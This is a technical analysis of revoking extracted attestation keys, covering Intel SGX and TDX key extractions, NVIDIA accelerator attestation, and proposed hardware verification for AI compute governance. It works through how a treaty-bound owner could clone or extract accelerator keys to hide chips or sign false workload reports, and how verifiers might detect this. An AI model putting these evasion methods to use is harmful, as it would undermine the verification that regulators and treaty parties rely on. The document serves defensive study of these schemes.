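Name base mode uses a basename, as the TPM scheme does. According to Intel's API documentation, Intel gave each company an identifier that had to appear in the basename, so a machine produced the same tag each time it attested to that company. Intel's verdict included the tag as an "EPID pseudonym", with 64 bytes for *B* and 64 for *K*. An attacker couldn't avoid repeating the tag by switching to random bases, because the service rejected unlinkable quotes from a company registered for linkable ones.

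Linkable mode would have exposed the seven votes in the Town Crier example. But the company had to compare the pseudonyms itself and, as with TPM basenames, couldn't pool its findings with other companies. Van Schaik and colleagues write that linkable mode lets a company recognise that their quotes come from a different machine. A company that has recorded the pseudonyms of its ten servers can do this, but a service open to the public has no record of who should be connecting.

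Some companies didn't need anonymous attestation. Anjuna, which sells software for running programs in enclaves, used ordinary certificates when its customers didn't need unlinkability, so it could issue new ones after an extraction.

### The attestation service's replies

A company didn't see Intel's revocation lists at work, only the status in the signed verdict. The Intel documentation gives separate replies for a revoked key, a revoked signature and a revoked group, and further replies for machines that need attention:

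| Reply | Meaning | What Intel must have to give it |
|---|---|---|
| KEY_REVOKED | The signing key is on the private-key list | The extracted key |
| SIGNATURE_REVOKED | Intel has revoked the signing key through one of its signatures | A signature made with the key |
| GROUP_REVOKED | Intel has revoked the whole group | No individual key or signature |
| GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE | The signature is valid, but the machine lacks a security update | No individual key or signature |
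| CONFIGURATION_NEEDED | The signature is valid, but the machine may need different settings | No individual key or signature |
| SW_HARDENING_NEEDED | The signature is valid, but the enclave may need protection in its own software | No individual key or signature |

With each of the three "revoked" replies, Intel told the company not to trust the quote. By contrast, Intel defined GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE to mean that it had not identified the machine as compromised and so had not revoked it, and that the company should decide for itself whether to trust the quote. Elephant, a user of Intel's developer forum, quoted the same definition from revision 2.0 of the documentation, so this wasn't a late change of policy.

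An honest owner who had not installed an update and a clone using a key extracted from an unpatched machine both got this reply. The company couldn't tell them apart unless Intel had put the key or one of its signatures on a revocation list.

### New keys for every affected machine

Keys other than the researchers' were probably at risk too. Van Bulck and colleagues say on their website that Foreshadow leaves no traces in typical log files, and that an attacker with full control of the machine can probably alter the logs anyway. So neither Intel nor a machine's owner could find out whether someone had copied the machine's key.

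Other people also had time to find the flaws. A team at KU Leuven in Belgium reported Foreshadow to Intel on 3 January 2018, and a second team, which had found it independently, reported it twenty days later. The public learned of it in August. Since two academic teams had found the flaw separately, a third group could have found it and told nobody. For SGAxe, the first results were public on 27 January 2020, but Intel scheduled the microcode update for 9 June, which gave attackers more than four months to exploit a published weakness.

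In a group of a million machines, attackers might have copied 200 keys, and researchers might have extracted two more and given them to Intel. If Intel adds those two to its revocation list, the attackers' 200 keys keep working. The list would stop only the researchers, who were the least likely to misuse their keys. Attackers could also keep extracting keys from unpatched machines, since the list does not repair them.

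Intel's remedy was "TCB recovery". The trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything that must work correctly for SGX to be secure, including the processor's microcode, which is low-level code that Intel can update. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes a process in which Intel adds the latest components to the TCB and everybody involved installs them. For an EPID machine, this worked as follows:

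1. Intel releases corrected microcode with a higher security version number.
2. The maker of the computer or its motherboard puts the microcode into an update for the BIOS, the software that starts the computer, and the owner installs it.
3. When the computer restarts, the processor derives new internal keys for the higher version.
4. The processor proves to Intel's provisioning server which processor it is and which version it has, and obtains a new EPID key.
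5. Intel's attestation service starts to report machines that still use the old version as out of date.

A clone can't get a new key this way. Each processor leaves the factory with another secret, the root provisioning key, and Intel keeps a copy. According to Anati's slides *SGX TCB Recovery* (2016), the machine uses its provisioning key to prove its identity to the provisioning server before it obtains its anonymous EPID key. Someone who has copied only the EPID key can't do this. The provisioning key let Intel tell the original chip from its clone without being able to trace the chip's later signatures.

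The version number prevents an unpatched machine from passing as patched. A processor can derive keys for its current version and older ones, but not for newer ones. An attacker who still has the original machine can update it and obtain a new EPID key like any other owner, but the new microcode is supposed to stop him from extracting that key.

The replacement therefore covered keys that nobody had reported, but it required a BIOS update from every honest owner. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX by Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, measured how long these updates took by searching six manufacturers' BIOS updates for the patches to six SGX vulnerabilities. The typical manufacturer took 52 days to release an update for half its products, while HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. These figures understate the delay, since they leave out products that never got an update and don't show how many owners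 installed one.

Microsoft delivered the Foreshadow fix through Windows in seven days, but a machine with the update could still count as out of date in attestation. An EPID machine derives its keys before the operating system starts, so microcode that Windows loads later can't raise the version number.

Intel also delayed the warnings. Intel explains that if it declared unpatched machines out of date immediately, a company might have to refuse service to a large share of its users. The grace period gives users time to update, but it also gives anyone with an extracted key the same period without a warning, because Intel's service can't distinguish that key from one belonging to an honest owner who is waiting for an update.

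Two further flaws in SGX became public on 9 August 2022, and van Schaik and colleagues found that affected machines still had full trust two months later. Intel had planned to complete the recovery by 7 March 2023, but it brought the date forward for some machines after the researchers contacted it. In the meantime, the researchers had registered a vulnerable server with the Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential contracts, and extracted a secret that let them decrypt the contracts' private data.

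### What happened to the old keys

In June 2020, The Hacker News reported that Intel would use a TCB recovery to invalidate all previously signed attestation keys, and quoted Intel as saying that microcode had already mitigated the flaw. "Invalidate" is too strong for an EPID key if the service returned GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE, because Intel left each company to decide whether to accept the key.

PowerDVD, the only program licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC, used SGX to protect the discs' decryption keys under the successor to the AACS system. Its developer chose to accept machines with the status GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE, presumably to avoid losing customers who hadn't updated. Van Schaik and colleagues could therefore extract attestation keys from unpatched machines with known attacks such as Foreshadow, which Intel had patched in 2018, and use the keys to study the program outside SGX.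 They also extracted disc decryption keys from its enclaves.

Even after the recovery, the private-key list would have been useful to a company with such a policy. If Intel had obtained one of these keys and listed it, PowerDVD's developer would have received KEY_REVOKED instead of GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE and could have refused that key without losing its other customers. But an attacker could then have extracted a key from another old machine, so the developer would also have had to stop accepting unpatched machines.

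No public record shows whether Intel ever listed the keys extracted in Foreshadow or SGAxe. The documentation confirms that the attestation service checked a private-key list, but it doesn't name any entries. The SGAxe key hadn't been revoked when the researchers tested it, though Intel may have revoked it later. Neither paper reports that the researchers gave Intel a key for the list. Intel could have used the code they sent to extract keys from its own machines, but those would have been different keys. It could also have refused to issue new keys to the researchers' processors, but that wouldn't have revoked the EPID keys they already held.

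Companies could download the signature list for any group from Intel's EPID attestation service, but not the private-key list. Intel could therefore block a key without giving a copy to everyone who checked signatures, which was an advantage over FIDO's public list. However, only someone who still had an extracted key could find out whether Intel had listed it, by signing a quote with the key and reading the service's reply. That test has been impossible since Intel shut down the service on 2 April 2025.

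## Identifiable keys in server chips and AI accelerators: the 2025 extractions

In the system that replaced EPID, each machine has its own certificate and shows it with every attestation. The machine is no longer anonymous, but Intel can revoke it by name. In October 2025, university researchers announced that they had extracted a key from this newer system. Intel revoked the key within two weeks, without needing the secret key.

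### A certificate for each server

Intel supports certificate-based attestation on all its products with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and on some with SGX. TDX protects a whole virtual machine, so a customer renting a server can run ordinary software instead of writing a special enclave.

The certificate vouches for a key called the provisioning certification key, or PCK. In its specification of these certificates, Intel (2020) defines the PCK as unique to one processor or multi-processor machine and to the current versions of its security-critical components. An attestation depends on three signatures:

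1. Intel signs the certificate for the machine's PCK.
2. The machine generates an attestation key and signs it with the PCK.
3. The machine signs a description of the virtual machine or enclave with the attestation key. The result is a quote, as it was with EPID.

A verifier follows these signatures back to Intel's root certificate and can do so without sending the quote to Intel.

Each certificate contains a 16-byte number that identifies the machine and stays the same when the owner installs security updates. Certificates for larger servers also contain a "platform instance ID". Anyone who receives a quote can learn which machine it supposedly came from. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, Benny_Intel announced a tool that reads the platform instance ID directly from a quote.

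Two verifiers can therefore compare records and follow a machine from one service to another, which was the original objection to giving each chip a certificate. The objection is weaker for a data-centre server, which belongs to a company and may serve hundreds of customers, so recognising it reveals little about any one person.

To revoke a machine, Intel adds its certificate to a certificate revocation list, a signed file that verifiers download. One machine can have several certificates, because a security update gives it a new PCK. If an attacker might hold keys for more than one version, Intel has to revoke each certificate. It can find them all by the number that stays the same across the machine's certificates.

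### How NVIDIA's accelerators attest

Data centres run large AI models mostly on accelerators, processors designed for the arithmetic these models need. NVIDIA's accelerators attest much as Intel's servers do. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on protecting AI workloads across processors and accelerators, describes the process for NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Each accelerator contains a device identity key. At startup, it derives an attestation key from measurements of its hardware and signs the new key with the identity key. The verifier sends a random number, which the accelerator includes in its signed report so that nobody can reuse an old report.

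NVIDIA runs a service that reports the status of individual certificates, whereas Intel uses a revocation list. According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, a verifier sends a certificate's identifier and receives a signed response of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The sample response in the documentation is valid for 24 hours. It is for a reference data certificate, not an accelerator certificate, but if accelerator certificates get the same period, a verifier would stop accepting a revoked one within a day.

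The drawback is that verifiers depend on NVIDIA's service. Intel, which offers its own attestation service for NVIDIA accelerators, notes that even a verifier that checks reports locally gets the certificate status from NVIDIA. A data centre without an internet connection can't check the status live.

NVIDIA also learns which certificates people ask about. Unusually many queries about one certificate could reveal clones, much as repeated requests could reveal them to the TPM's privacy certification authority. It's unclear whether NVIDIA looks for such patterns.

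If the service reports a revoked certificate in the accelerator's chain, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. Revocation could therefore deprive an owner of expensive hardware because somebody else cloned it, at least for work that requires attestation.

### The TEE.fail bot

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area such as an SGX enclave or a TDX virtual machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe extracting a genuine PCK from an Intel server rated "UpToDate", the highest level of trust. They needed physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. With the key, they could produce valid quotes for unprotected software running on any computer.

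Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (28 October 2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. Intel says it still considers physical attacks of this type outside the scope of its processors' protections. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel told them that no microcode update could fix the underlying weakness.

Intel therefore couldn't respond as it had to the SGX attacks of 2018 and 2020, when it patched the processors and then issued new keys. New keys for unrepaired servers would be just as easy to extract, so revoking individual keys matters more now than it did then.

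The researchers also ran a public bot that issued false attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel announced on its developer forum in November 2025 that it had updated its revocation lists in response. It asked verifiers to check that their copy dated from after 2 pm Pacific Standard Time on 9 November, twelve days after the security announcement. A verifier with the new list should reject the bot's attestations.

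To revoke the key, Intel only had to know which certificate to list. A quote normally comes with its certificate, so anyone at Intel could have found it by requesting one quote from the bot. Intel doesn't explain how it identified the machine, and the researchers, who had reported the attack to Intel, may have told it.

Intel might have been able to work out the secret key as well. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for data-centre operators, describes a type of registration in which a server encrypts its platform keys and sends them to Intel, which stores them and uses them to generate the server's certificate. But the revocation list contains certificates, so Intel didn't need the secret key.

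Intel had to revoke the certificate for the PCK. Blocking one attestation key would have achieved little, because anyone who holds a PCK can immediately generate another attestation key and sign it.

A list of certificates is also safer to publish than a list of secrets such as FIDO's RogueList, because nobody can sign anything with a certificate's serial number.

### Verifiers with an old list

The bot came with a zip file that included a sample tool for checking its quotes. The tool used a stored copy of Intel's revocation list from before the update, and Intel warned that the tool would still accept the bot's quotes. Checking a quote with software from the same stranger therefore provides little assurance. The old list was presumably a genuine Intel file with a valid signature, so checking the signature alone would not have revealed the problem.

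Ordinary verifiers can have old lists too. Intel's terms require companies to store verification data for live services instead of downloading it each time they check a quote. According to Intel's current guide, the data expires 30 days after download. Under that rule, a verifier that fetched the list on the morning of 9 November 2025 could have kept using it until 9 December. The forum notice was in effect a request to refresh early, and it could help only the companies that read it.

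Some verifiers may wait even longer, because Intel lets them accept expired data. Intel presents this option as a way to give machines more time to install updates. A company might also use it to keep serving customers when it can't reach the server that supplies revocation lists. But if the company ignores its list's expiry date, it may never learn that Intel has revoked a key.

EPID verifiers didn't have this problem when they used Intel's attestation service, because Intel could apply a new entry for all of them at once. Companies that check quotes themselves no longer depend on that service, but each must keep its own list current.

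A verifier can guard against old lists because Intel's lists include an issue date, a date for the next update and a list number. It can refuse any list that is past its next-update date or has a lower number than one it has already seen.

### If the bot had used an anonymous key

If the researchers had run the same bot with an EPID or DAA key and random bases, the revocation authority could have collected any number of false attestations. Each would have contained a valid proof and a new tag (*B*, *K*), but no certificate and no *f*. The authority would have had strong evidence that somebody had extracted a key, but without *f* it could not have added that key to the private-key revocation list.

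Collecting more signatures wouldn't have changed this. If two bots had appeared, the authority couldn't even have told whether they used the same key.

The authority could have asked the researchers for the key, and they would probably have handed it over. If the operator had refused, the police might have seized the server and found the key in its memory. Neither approach works against a criminal who runs the bot from a country where the police won't help.

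A public bot removes one obstacle to revocation, because the authority knows that an extracted key made every signature from the bot. With EPID, the authority could therefore have used signature-based revocation, which the TPM scheme and FIDO's ECDAA don't offer.

Basenames would also have helped. A website using one could ask the bot to attest, note the value of *K* in the reply, and refuse that value from then on. But every website would have to do this for itself, whereas with certificates, Intel needed only one quote from the bot to revoke the key for every verifier.

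### Keys that attackers use quietly

The researchers wanted people to know about the bot, but an attacker who wants to keep using an extracted key would use it quietly. The certificate alone wouldn't expose the attacker, because a quote from a clone looks just like one from the original machine, and Intel has no reason to revoke a certificate that nobody has reported.

In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod raises the possibility that an attacker could extract a key from a processor months or years before a company buys and installs it, for instance if the processor is second-hand. The attacker could wait to use the key, because Intel's certificates are valid for about seven years.

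Certificates allow a defence that works even if nobody discovers the extraction. A verifier can keep a list of machines it trusts and reject keys from all others, including keys Intel doesn't know about. It can't keep such a list for chips that sign anonymously with random bases, because it can't recognise individual chips.

After earlier physical attacks on SGX in 2025, Intel pointed out that owners can show which machines they control by identifying their certificates. Chuang and colleagues report that several services were introducing lists of trusted processors, or checks that a machine is in a secure data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain network on such chips, similarly finds that every network that published a response to the attacks either already controlled who could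 run a machine or started to do so. This was a considerable retreat for any network that had previously required only a valid attestation.

Intel is developing a standard way to keep track of trusted machines. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, propose a signed statement that a machine with a particular platform instance ID belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company. The owner or another party that the verifier trusts signs the statement, and the verifier compares the ID in it with the one in the quote. If an attacker extracts a key from his own server, the quotes he signs with it will still carry a valid Intel certificate, but he won't have a cloud company's statement for that server.

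This doesn't fully solve Elod's problem. If an attacker copies a processor's key before a cloud company buys the processor and vouches for the machine, the attacker's clone will have the same ID and pass the check. According to the Ritual employee's review, a factory reset gives the machine a new platform instance ID. The company could therefore reset each machine before vouching for it, leaving the clone with the old ID. The clone would still pass with any verifier that checks only the Intel certificate, unless Intel revoked that certificate.

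An insider at the data centre could also extract a key after the company has issued its statement vouching for the machine. Bronk and colleagues provide no way to revoke the statement within the attestation process, so its expiry date is the only automatic limit on how long it stays valid. They recommend short validity periods, but Intel's software sets five years by default.

### TEE.fail and NVIDIA's accelerators

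In their summary of TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues claim only that they subverted Intel's attestation and passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. A genuine accelerator signed that NVIDIA attestation, and they don't claim to have obtained its key. The Hacker News (2025) could give the impression that they had, because it quoted the researchers as saying that extracted attestation keys could be used to compromise NVIDIA's protection for AI workloads.

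They tested this on two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. A customer of the chat service could have wrongly believed that the operator was unable to read the conversations.

NVIDIA's report shows that a genuine accelerator in the right mode answered the verifier. The customer also needs to know that this accelerator is working for the protected virtual machine that will receive the data. Intel's attestation provides the evidence for the virtual machine, so a forged Intel quote can undermine the check even when NVIDIA's signature is valid.

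NVIDIA's revocation service would not have stopped this attack. It would have correctly returned "good" for the accelerator's certificate, because nobody had copied the accelerator's key. Intel's certificate was the one that needed revoking. Revoking the accelerator's would have penalized its owner without stopping the attacker, who could have used an attestation from another accelerator.

One search of the preprint server arXiv for papers since October 2025 found no extraction of an accelerator's own attestation key. The search didn't cover news reports or manufacturers' security advisories, so it could have missed extractions disclosed there, as well as any that were never disclosed.

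The closest result was *GPUBreach* (2026), which describes an attack on the memory of NVIDIA processors in desktop computers and workstations. In 44 of 1,000 attempts, a malicious program recovered a private encryption key that another program on the same machine had placed in the processor's memory for less than a millisecond at a time. The device identity key is a different target because it is built into the accelerator and authenticates the hardware itself.

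## A secretly cloned AI accelerator key under anonymous attestation

Several proposals for governing AI would give an AI accelerator's owner a reason to extract its attestation key, even if nobody has yet done so. Under these proposals, a government or treaty body would use statements signed by the accelerators to learn where they are and what they are computing. An owner who had copied a signing key could sign false statements.

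### What the proposals ask accelerators to prove

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smugglers still get some into China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examined how a regulator could check where a chip is, and later reports build on it.

In the usual design, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with a private key that no other chip has, and the landmark measures how long the answer takes. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 10-millisecond round trip over fibre means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several landmarks narrow down its location. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since congestion or an indirect route also causes delay.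 *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators could assume the worst about any chip they can't locate.

Verifying chips' location is fairly cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) repeats an estimate of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute says that NVIDIA's processors already contain the necessary key, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool verifies chips' identity and location. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors and that NVIDIA will require some AI data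 centres outside the United States to use it. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users. It was still a bill when The Standard published *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

O'Gara and colleagues also discuss attestation of workloads and of cluster configuration, meaning which accelerators work together. To attest workloads, a meter on the chip would count clock cycles or some other measure of activity, and the chip would sign the count. To attest cluster configuration, accelerators would check each other's cryptographic identities before exchanging data and refuse to connect to more than a set number of others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes such on-chip features among six possible layers of verification. It rates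 them highest for transparency but warns of "severe security challenges". Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by function and says hardly anyone has examined those in policy proposals from an engineering perspective.

### Which proposals would keep the chip anonymous

This literature often discusses privacy, but usually the privacy of models, code and data. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple want developers to be able to prove that a model passed certain safety tests without exposing sensitive information. The chip that attests to the result can still be identifiable. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes attestation by trusted execution environments as using "a unique cryptographic identity".

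A regulator checking locations normally wants to know which chip produced the response. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be and verify that it is there, even after several changes of owner. An anonymous signature would show only that some genuine chip was in Singapore, not whether a particular shipment had left.

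*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) comes closest to proposing an anonymous chip. It describes a tamper-proof enclosure containing the accelerator and a small "guarantee processor", which checks claims about how the accelerator is used and can enforce rules. The device could check its own location with a landmark, potentially without identifying itself. If it then enforced the rules itself, for instance by refusing to run in a prohibited country, no outside party would need to know which chip it was.

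### What they say about extracted keys

O'Gara and colleagues describe how an owner who can read a chip's key could defeat location checks by loading the key onto a second chip, which answers the landmarks while the first goes somewhere else. They conclude that location checks need keys that owners can't read. They suggest memory that wipes itself when tampered with, and enclosures with sensors that disable the chip, but point out that electronic protections may stop working when someone disconnects the power.

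*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same point for treaties but assumes a much stronger attacker, a state with physical access to the chips and potentially billions of dollars to spend on cheating. It says that existing chips are probably not secure enough and that better ones would take at least two years. A secure processor and a tamper-proof box fitted around existing accelerators might be quicker, taking one to two years to develop and another year to produce.

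ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* calls the chip's private key "unextractable". GeoComply has a commercial interest in this technology. Intel also kept its attestation keys in protected hardware, but researchers extracted them in 2018, 2020 and 2025.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) try to do without keys. Tiny manufacturing differences make supposedly identical graphics processors (GPUs) behave slightly differently. Their program makes the many processing units on a GPU race to read and increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed changes the details of the race. Before selling a GPU, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. A server would later send one of those seeds, check that the fingerprint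 matched, and time the reply. Each check would use a new seed, so the owner couldn't replay an old answer.

Tee and Happel ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better of two runs identified it every time. But 24 GPUs is a small sample, and they haven't shown that fingerprints stay stable as chips age or change temperature. The timing also looks difficult. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who could speed it up by 1% would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 2,900 kilometres through fibre and back. The manufacturer would also have to run each GPU for about seven hours before selling it, assuming one seed a day for three years and eight recorded runs per seed, as in their test.

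A fingerprint is also not anonymous, since its purpose is to recognise one particular chip, and neither are the unique keys in the other proposals. An authority that can identify a chip can revoke it by name, so a list of extracted secrets would add little. Where O'Gara and colleagues and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* discuss extraction, they recommend better protection of the key rather than such a list.

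### Forty clones of one accelerator

These proposals don't call for anonymous attestation with a private-key revocation list, so the following case is hypothetical and its numbers are illustrative.

O'Gara and colleagues observe that governments consider information about their military computing especially sensitive, and that fear of leaks could itself make an AI race worse. Two rival states might agree to prove that their declared accelerators are doing only permitted work, but refuse to let each other track individual accelerators from one building to another. Anonymous attestation seems to let them do both.

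Suppose an owner has declared 10,000 accelerators under such a treaty. Each generated its own secret *f* and received a credential from the manufacturer, which never saw *f*. Each signs one statement a day for the treaty's verifier. The owner now secretly extracts the key from one accelerator and sets up 40 clones, each of which also signs one statement a day.

If the accelerators sign with random bases, the verifier receives 10,040 valid signatures a day and can't link any of them. If they all use a basename that includes the date, the verifier can count repeats of *K* within each day, as a TPM verifier can.

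| Each day | Random bases | One basename a day |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signatures | 10,040 | 10,040 |
| Different values of K | 10,040 | 10,000 |
| Signatures with the cloned key's value | Unknown to the verifier | 41 |
| Signatures that the private-key list rejects | 0 | 0 |

The list rejects no signatures in either case, because nobody has given the authority the extracted key. With the daily basename, however, the verifier can limit the damage without the key by accepting each value of *K* once a day and refusing the other 40 signatures. It can't tell whether the signature it accepts came from the original accelerator or a clone, but the owner can get only one signature a day accepted from that key.

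With random bases, the verifier can detect the clones only by counting signatures. It expects 10,000 and gets 10,040. But the owner can easily bring the total back to 10,000 by taking 40 genuine accelerators out of the declared data centre and letting the clones sign in their place. This substitution is also a more likely reason to make clones, since a clone can be an ordinary computer, and the 40 accelerators it frees can do forbidden work elsewhere.

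Suppose the authority somehow obtains the key after 180 days. If the verifier has kept all its records, it has 180 × 10,040 = 1,807,200 signatures to recheck. With random bases, each signature has its own *B*, so the verifier must compute *B*^*f* for each one. A processor core that performs 10,000 exponentiations a second would finish in about three minutes. The tags would take up about 235 megabytes on a 256-bit curve. With daily basenames, all signatures from one day share a base, so the verifier needs only 180 exponentiations and can look up each result among that day's tags.

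The recheck finds 41 × 180 = 7,380 signatures. An honest accelerator would have made 180, so the recheck is good evidence of cloning even without a confession. If the owner started the clones after the accelerator began to attest, the records also show which day they started. But the verifier can't tell the genuine accelerator's 180 signatures from the clones' 7,200. And if the owner had hidden 40 accelerators and let the clones sign in their place, the recheck wouldn't show where those accelerators went or what they did for six months.

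Once the key is on the list, all 41 daily signatures fail. The owner can no longer use the original accelerator or its 40 cheap clones for attestation, but may already have extracted another key.

### What repeat counting misses

Repeat counting works well against the owner who copied one key 40 times, but it fails if he extracts 40 keys and uses each once a day.

In that version, the owner opens the 40 accelerators he wants to hide, copies a key from each, and loads the 40 keys into programs at the declared data centre. The accelerators go to the secret site and never attest again. The verifier still gets 10,000 signatures a day with 10,000 different values of *K*, as it should. A location check would also pass, because the programs are running where the accelerators are supposed to be.

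The owner doesn't need to move anything if he only wants to lie about the workload. He can extract an accelerator's key, stop the accelerator from attesting, and use a program to sign a report that the accelerator spent the day answering customers' questions when it was training a forbidden model. The key produces only one signature, so there is no duplicate to count. Only the report's content is false, and the tag carries no information about that content.

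These attacks cost more, since hiding 1,000 accelerators would take 1,000 extractions instead of one. If each extraction cost $10,000, the total would be $10 million. That might deter a company, but it is small compared with the billions that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* assumes a state might spend.

Even clones that share one key can avoid attention if the treaty has several verifiers. If five verifiers use their own basenames and the owner divides the 41 signatures evenly among them, each sees one value eight or nine times. As in the TPM scheme, they can't add up their counts. With 41 verifiers, none would see a repeat. A shared basename would let the verifiers combine their counts, but it would also let them link each honest accelerator's signatures across all their records.

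The length of the period also affects whether the verifier notices the clone. With a new basename every hour, the owner could spread the 41 signatures over the day, so that each hour had only one or two. The verifier might attribute a second signature to a retry after a network fault. With a weekly basename, an honest accelerator's value would appear seven times and the cloned one 287 times, which is hard to explain by retries. But the verifier could then link seven days of statements from every honest accelerator.

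If each accelerator signs only once a day under a daily basename, honest owners lose almost no privacy, because the verifier has no other signatures to link. They lose more when accelerators attest more often. With hourly reports, the verifier could link an accelerator's 24 statements from one day and see, for example, when that accelerator changed from training to other work. It could profile each of the 10,000 accelerators this way, but would have to start again each midnight, when the basename changes.

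Anonymity is also weaker here than the mathematics suggests. A landmark can estimate the accelerator's location by timing its reply, and the network address may reveal the building. If that building has only eight accelerators, the signature could only have come from one of those eight, whichever base the accelerator used.

### How could the authority get the key?

The private-key list would be very useful if the authority could get the key on the first day instead of the 180th. In earlier cases, extracted keys became known, or might have, in several ways. Most of these depend on the attacker letting something out of his control, which an owner who cheats on a treaty doesn't need to do.

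Unlike the people who published AACS player keys in 2007, the owner of the cloned accelerator would harm himself by publishing its key. The key would go on the revocation list, and the verifier could find all his old false statements with three minutes of computing. SlySoft may have withheld player keys to protect its business, and a state would have a stronger reason to withhold its key, since publication would prove that it had broken a treaty.

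Investigators can take apart a program that an attacker sells or gives away to look for the key. But the forty clones run inside the owner's building, and nobody else receives a copy. Even if an outsider got hold of a clone, it might not contain the key, because the owner can keep the key on one server that does the signing for all the clones.

Police with a warrant could search a private company and might find the key in a computer's memory. This is plausible if the company is cheating in its own country and the government wants to catch it, but not if the government itself is cheating. Avellar and Grunewald explain that US authorities enforcing export controls can fine foreign firms unilaterally but need indictment and extradition to arrest anyone abroad. The owner could also protect the extracted key with the kind of device meant to protect accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues note that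 some commercial security modules already delete their keys when they detect tampering, so opening the module would destroy the evidence.

**Informants and spies** look like the best chance against a state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses whistleblower programmes, which could help to verify almost any rule. The key is only a number of up to 78 digits on a typical curve, so an engineer with access to it could write it on a slip of paper. The authority could easily test the number against one day's stored signatures. Forty-one matches would confirm the engineer's story, and the engineer couldn't have faked them because the verifier had recorded the signatures long before.

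But few people would have access to the key, so most informants couldn't supply it. A technician might instead report that a van took 40 accelerators away in March, or that engineers had opened the accelerator with a certain serial number. That could justify an inspection, and it would be enough to revoke a certificate, but to revoke an anonymous attestation key, the authority has to put the key itself on the revocation list, and it can't get the key from a serial number.

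*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* expects states to use intelligence services, including cyber operations, to look for hidden data centres. A service that broke into the right server could also copy the key. It might then prefer to keep watching rather than hand the key to the authority, because the clones' signatures would start to fail the day after the authority listed it, and the owner would know that someone had been inside his network.

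Researchers extract keys from their own machines. If they broke the same model of accelerator and reported it, the authority would learn that extraction was possible, and perhaps how much it cost. But as with SGX, it could add only the researchers' keys to the revocation list, not the key the owner had cloned.

If the manufacturer had generated the keys and kept copies in a database, it could find the cloned key even if the owner said nothing. It could test all 10,040 signatures from one day against all 10,000 keys, which would take about 100 million exponentiations, or under three hours on one processor core. The cloned key would be the one that matched 41 signatures.

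This is the most reliable route, but the states would have no reason to accept it. As with Intel's factory keys, whoever held the database could also trace and clone honest chips, and here the holder might be a rival government. The search would still miss an owner who extracted 40 keys and used each once, because each key would match only one signature, as an honest accelerator's key would.

An owner who keeps the key in-house therefore mainly has to worry about his own staff and foreign spies. The designers of an attestation scheme cannot arrange for either. The example uses 180 days, but the period could as easily be the accelerator's whole working life, which O'Gara and colleagues put at around three years.

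### Signature-based revocation

With EPID's signature-based revocation, the authority could block the original accelerator and all 40 clones at once by listing one of their signatures.

Without the key, the authority needs a reason to blame a particular signature. With random bases, a signature it picked blindly would have a 41 in 10,040 chance, or about 0.4%, of coming from the cloned key. If the signature came from any other key, listing it would shut out an honest accelerator. Inspectors could provide better evidence. If they find no accelerator in a rack from which one supposedly attested that morning, the authority can list that morning's signature, provided the verifier recorded where each signature came from. If 40 different keys had been used once each, the authority would have to find 40 bad signatures.

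With a daily basename, the 41 matching values give the authority a reason to revoke the key on the first day. It can list one of the matching signatures to block the key permanently, which counting repeats alone doesn't do. Using both methods together is probably the strongest defence that anonymous attestation offers against copies of a single key.

### Expiring credentials

If credentials expired every month, a clone would stop working unless someone renewed its credential. The issuer would have to recognise each chip at renewal, using a second key that the attacker hadn't copied, as Intel did when it replaced the EPID keys in SGX machines. This works against an attacker who copied the key once and no longer has the chip.

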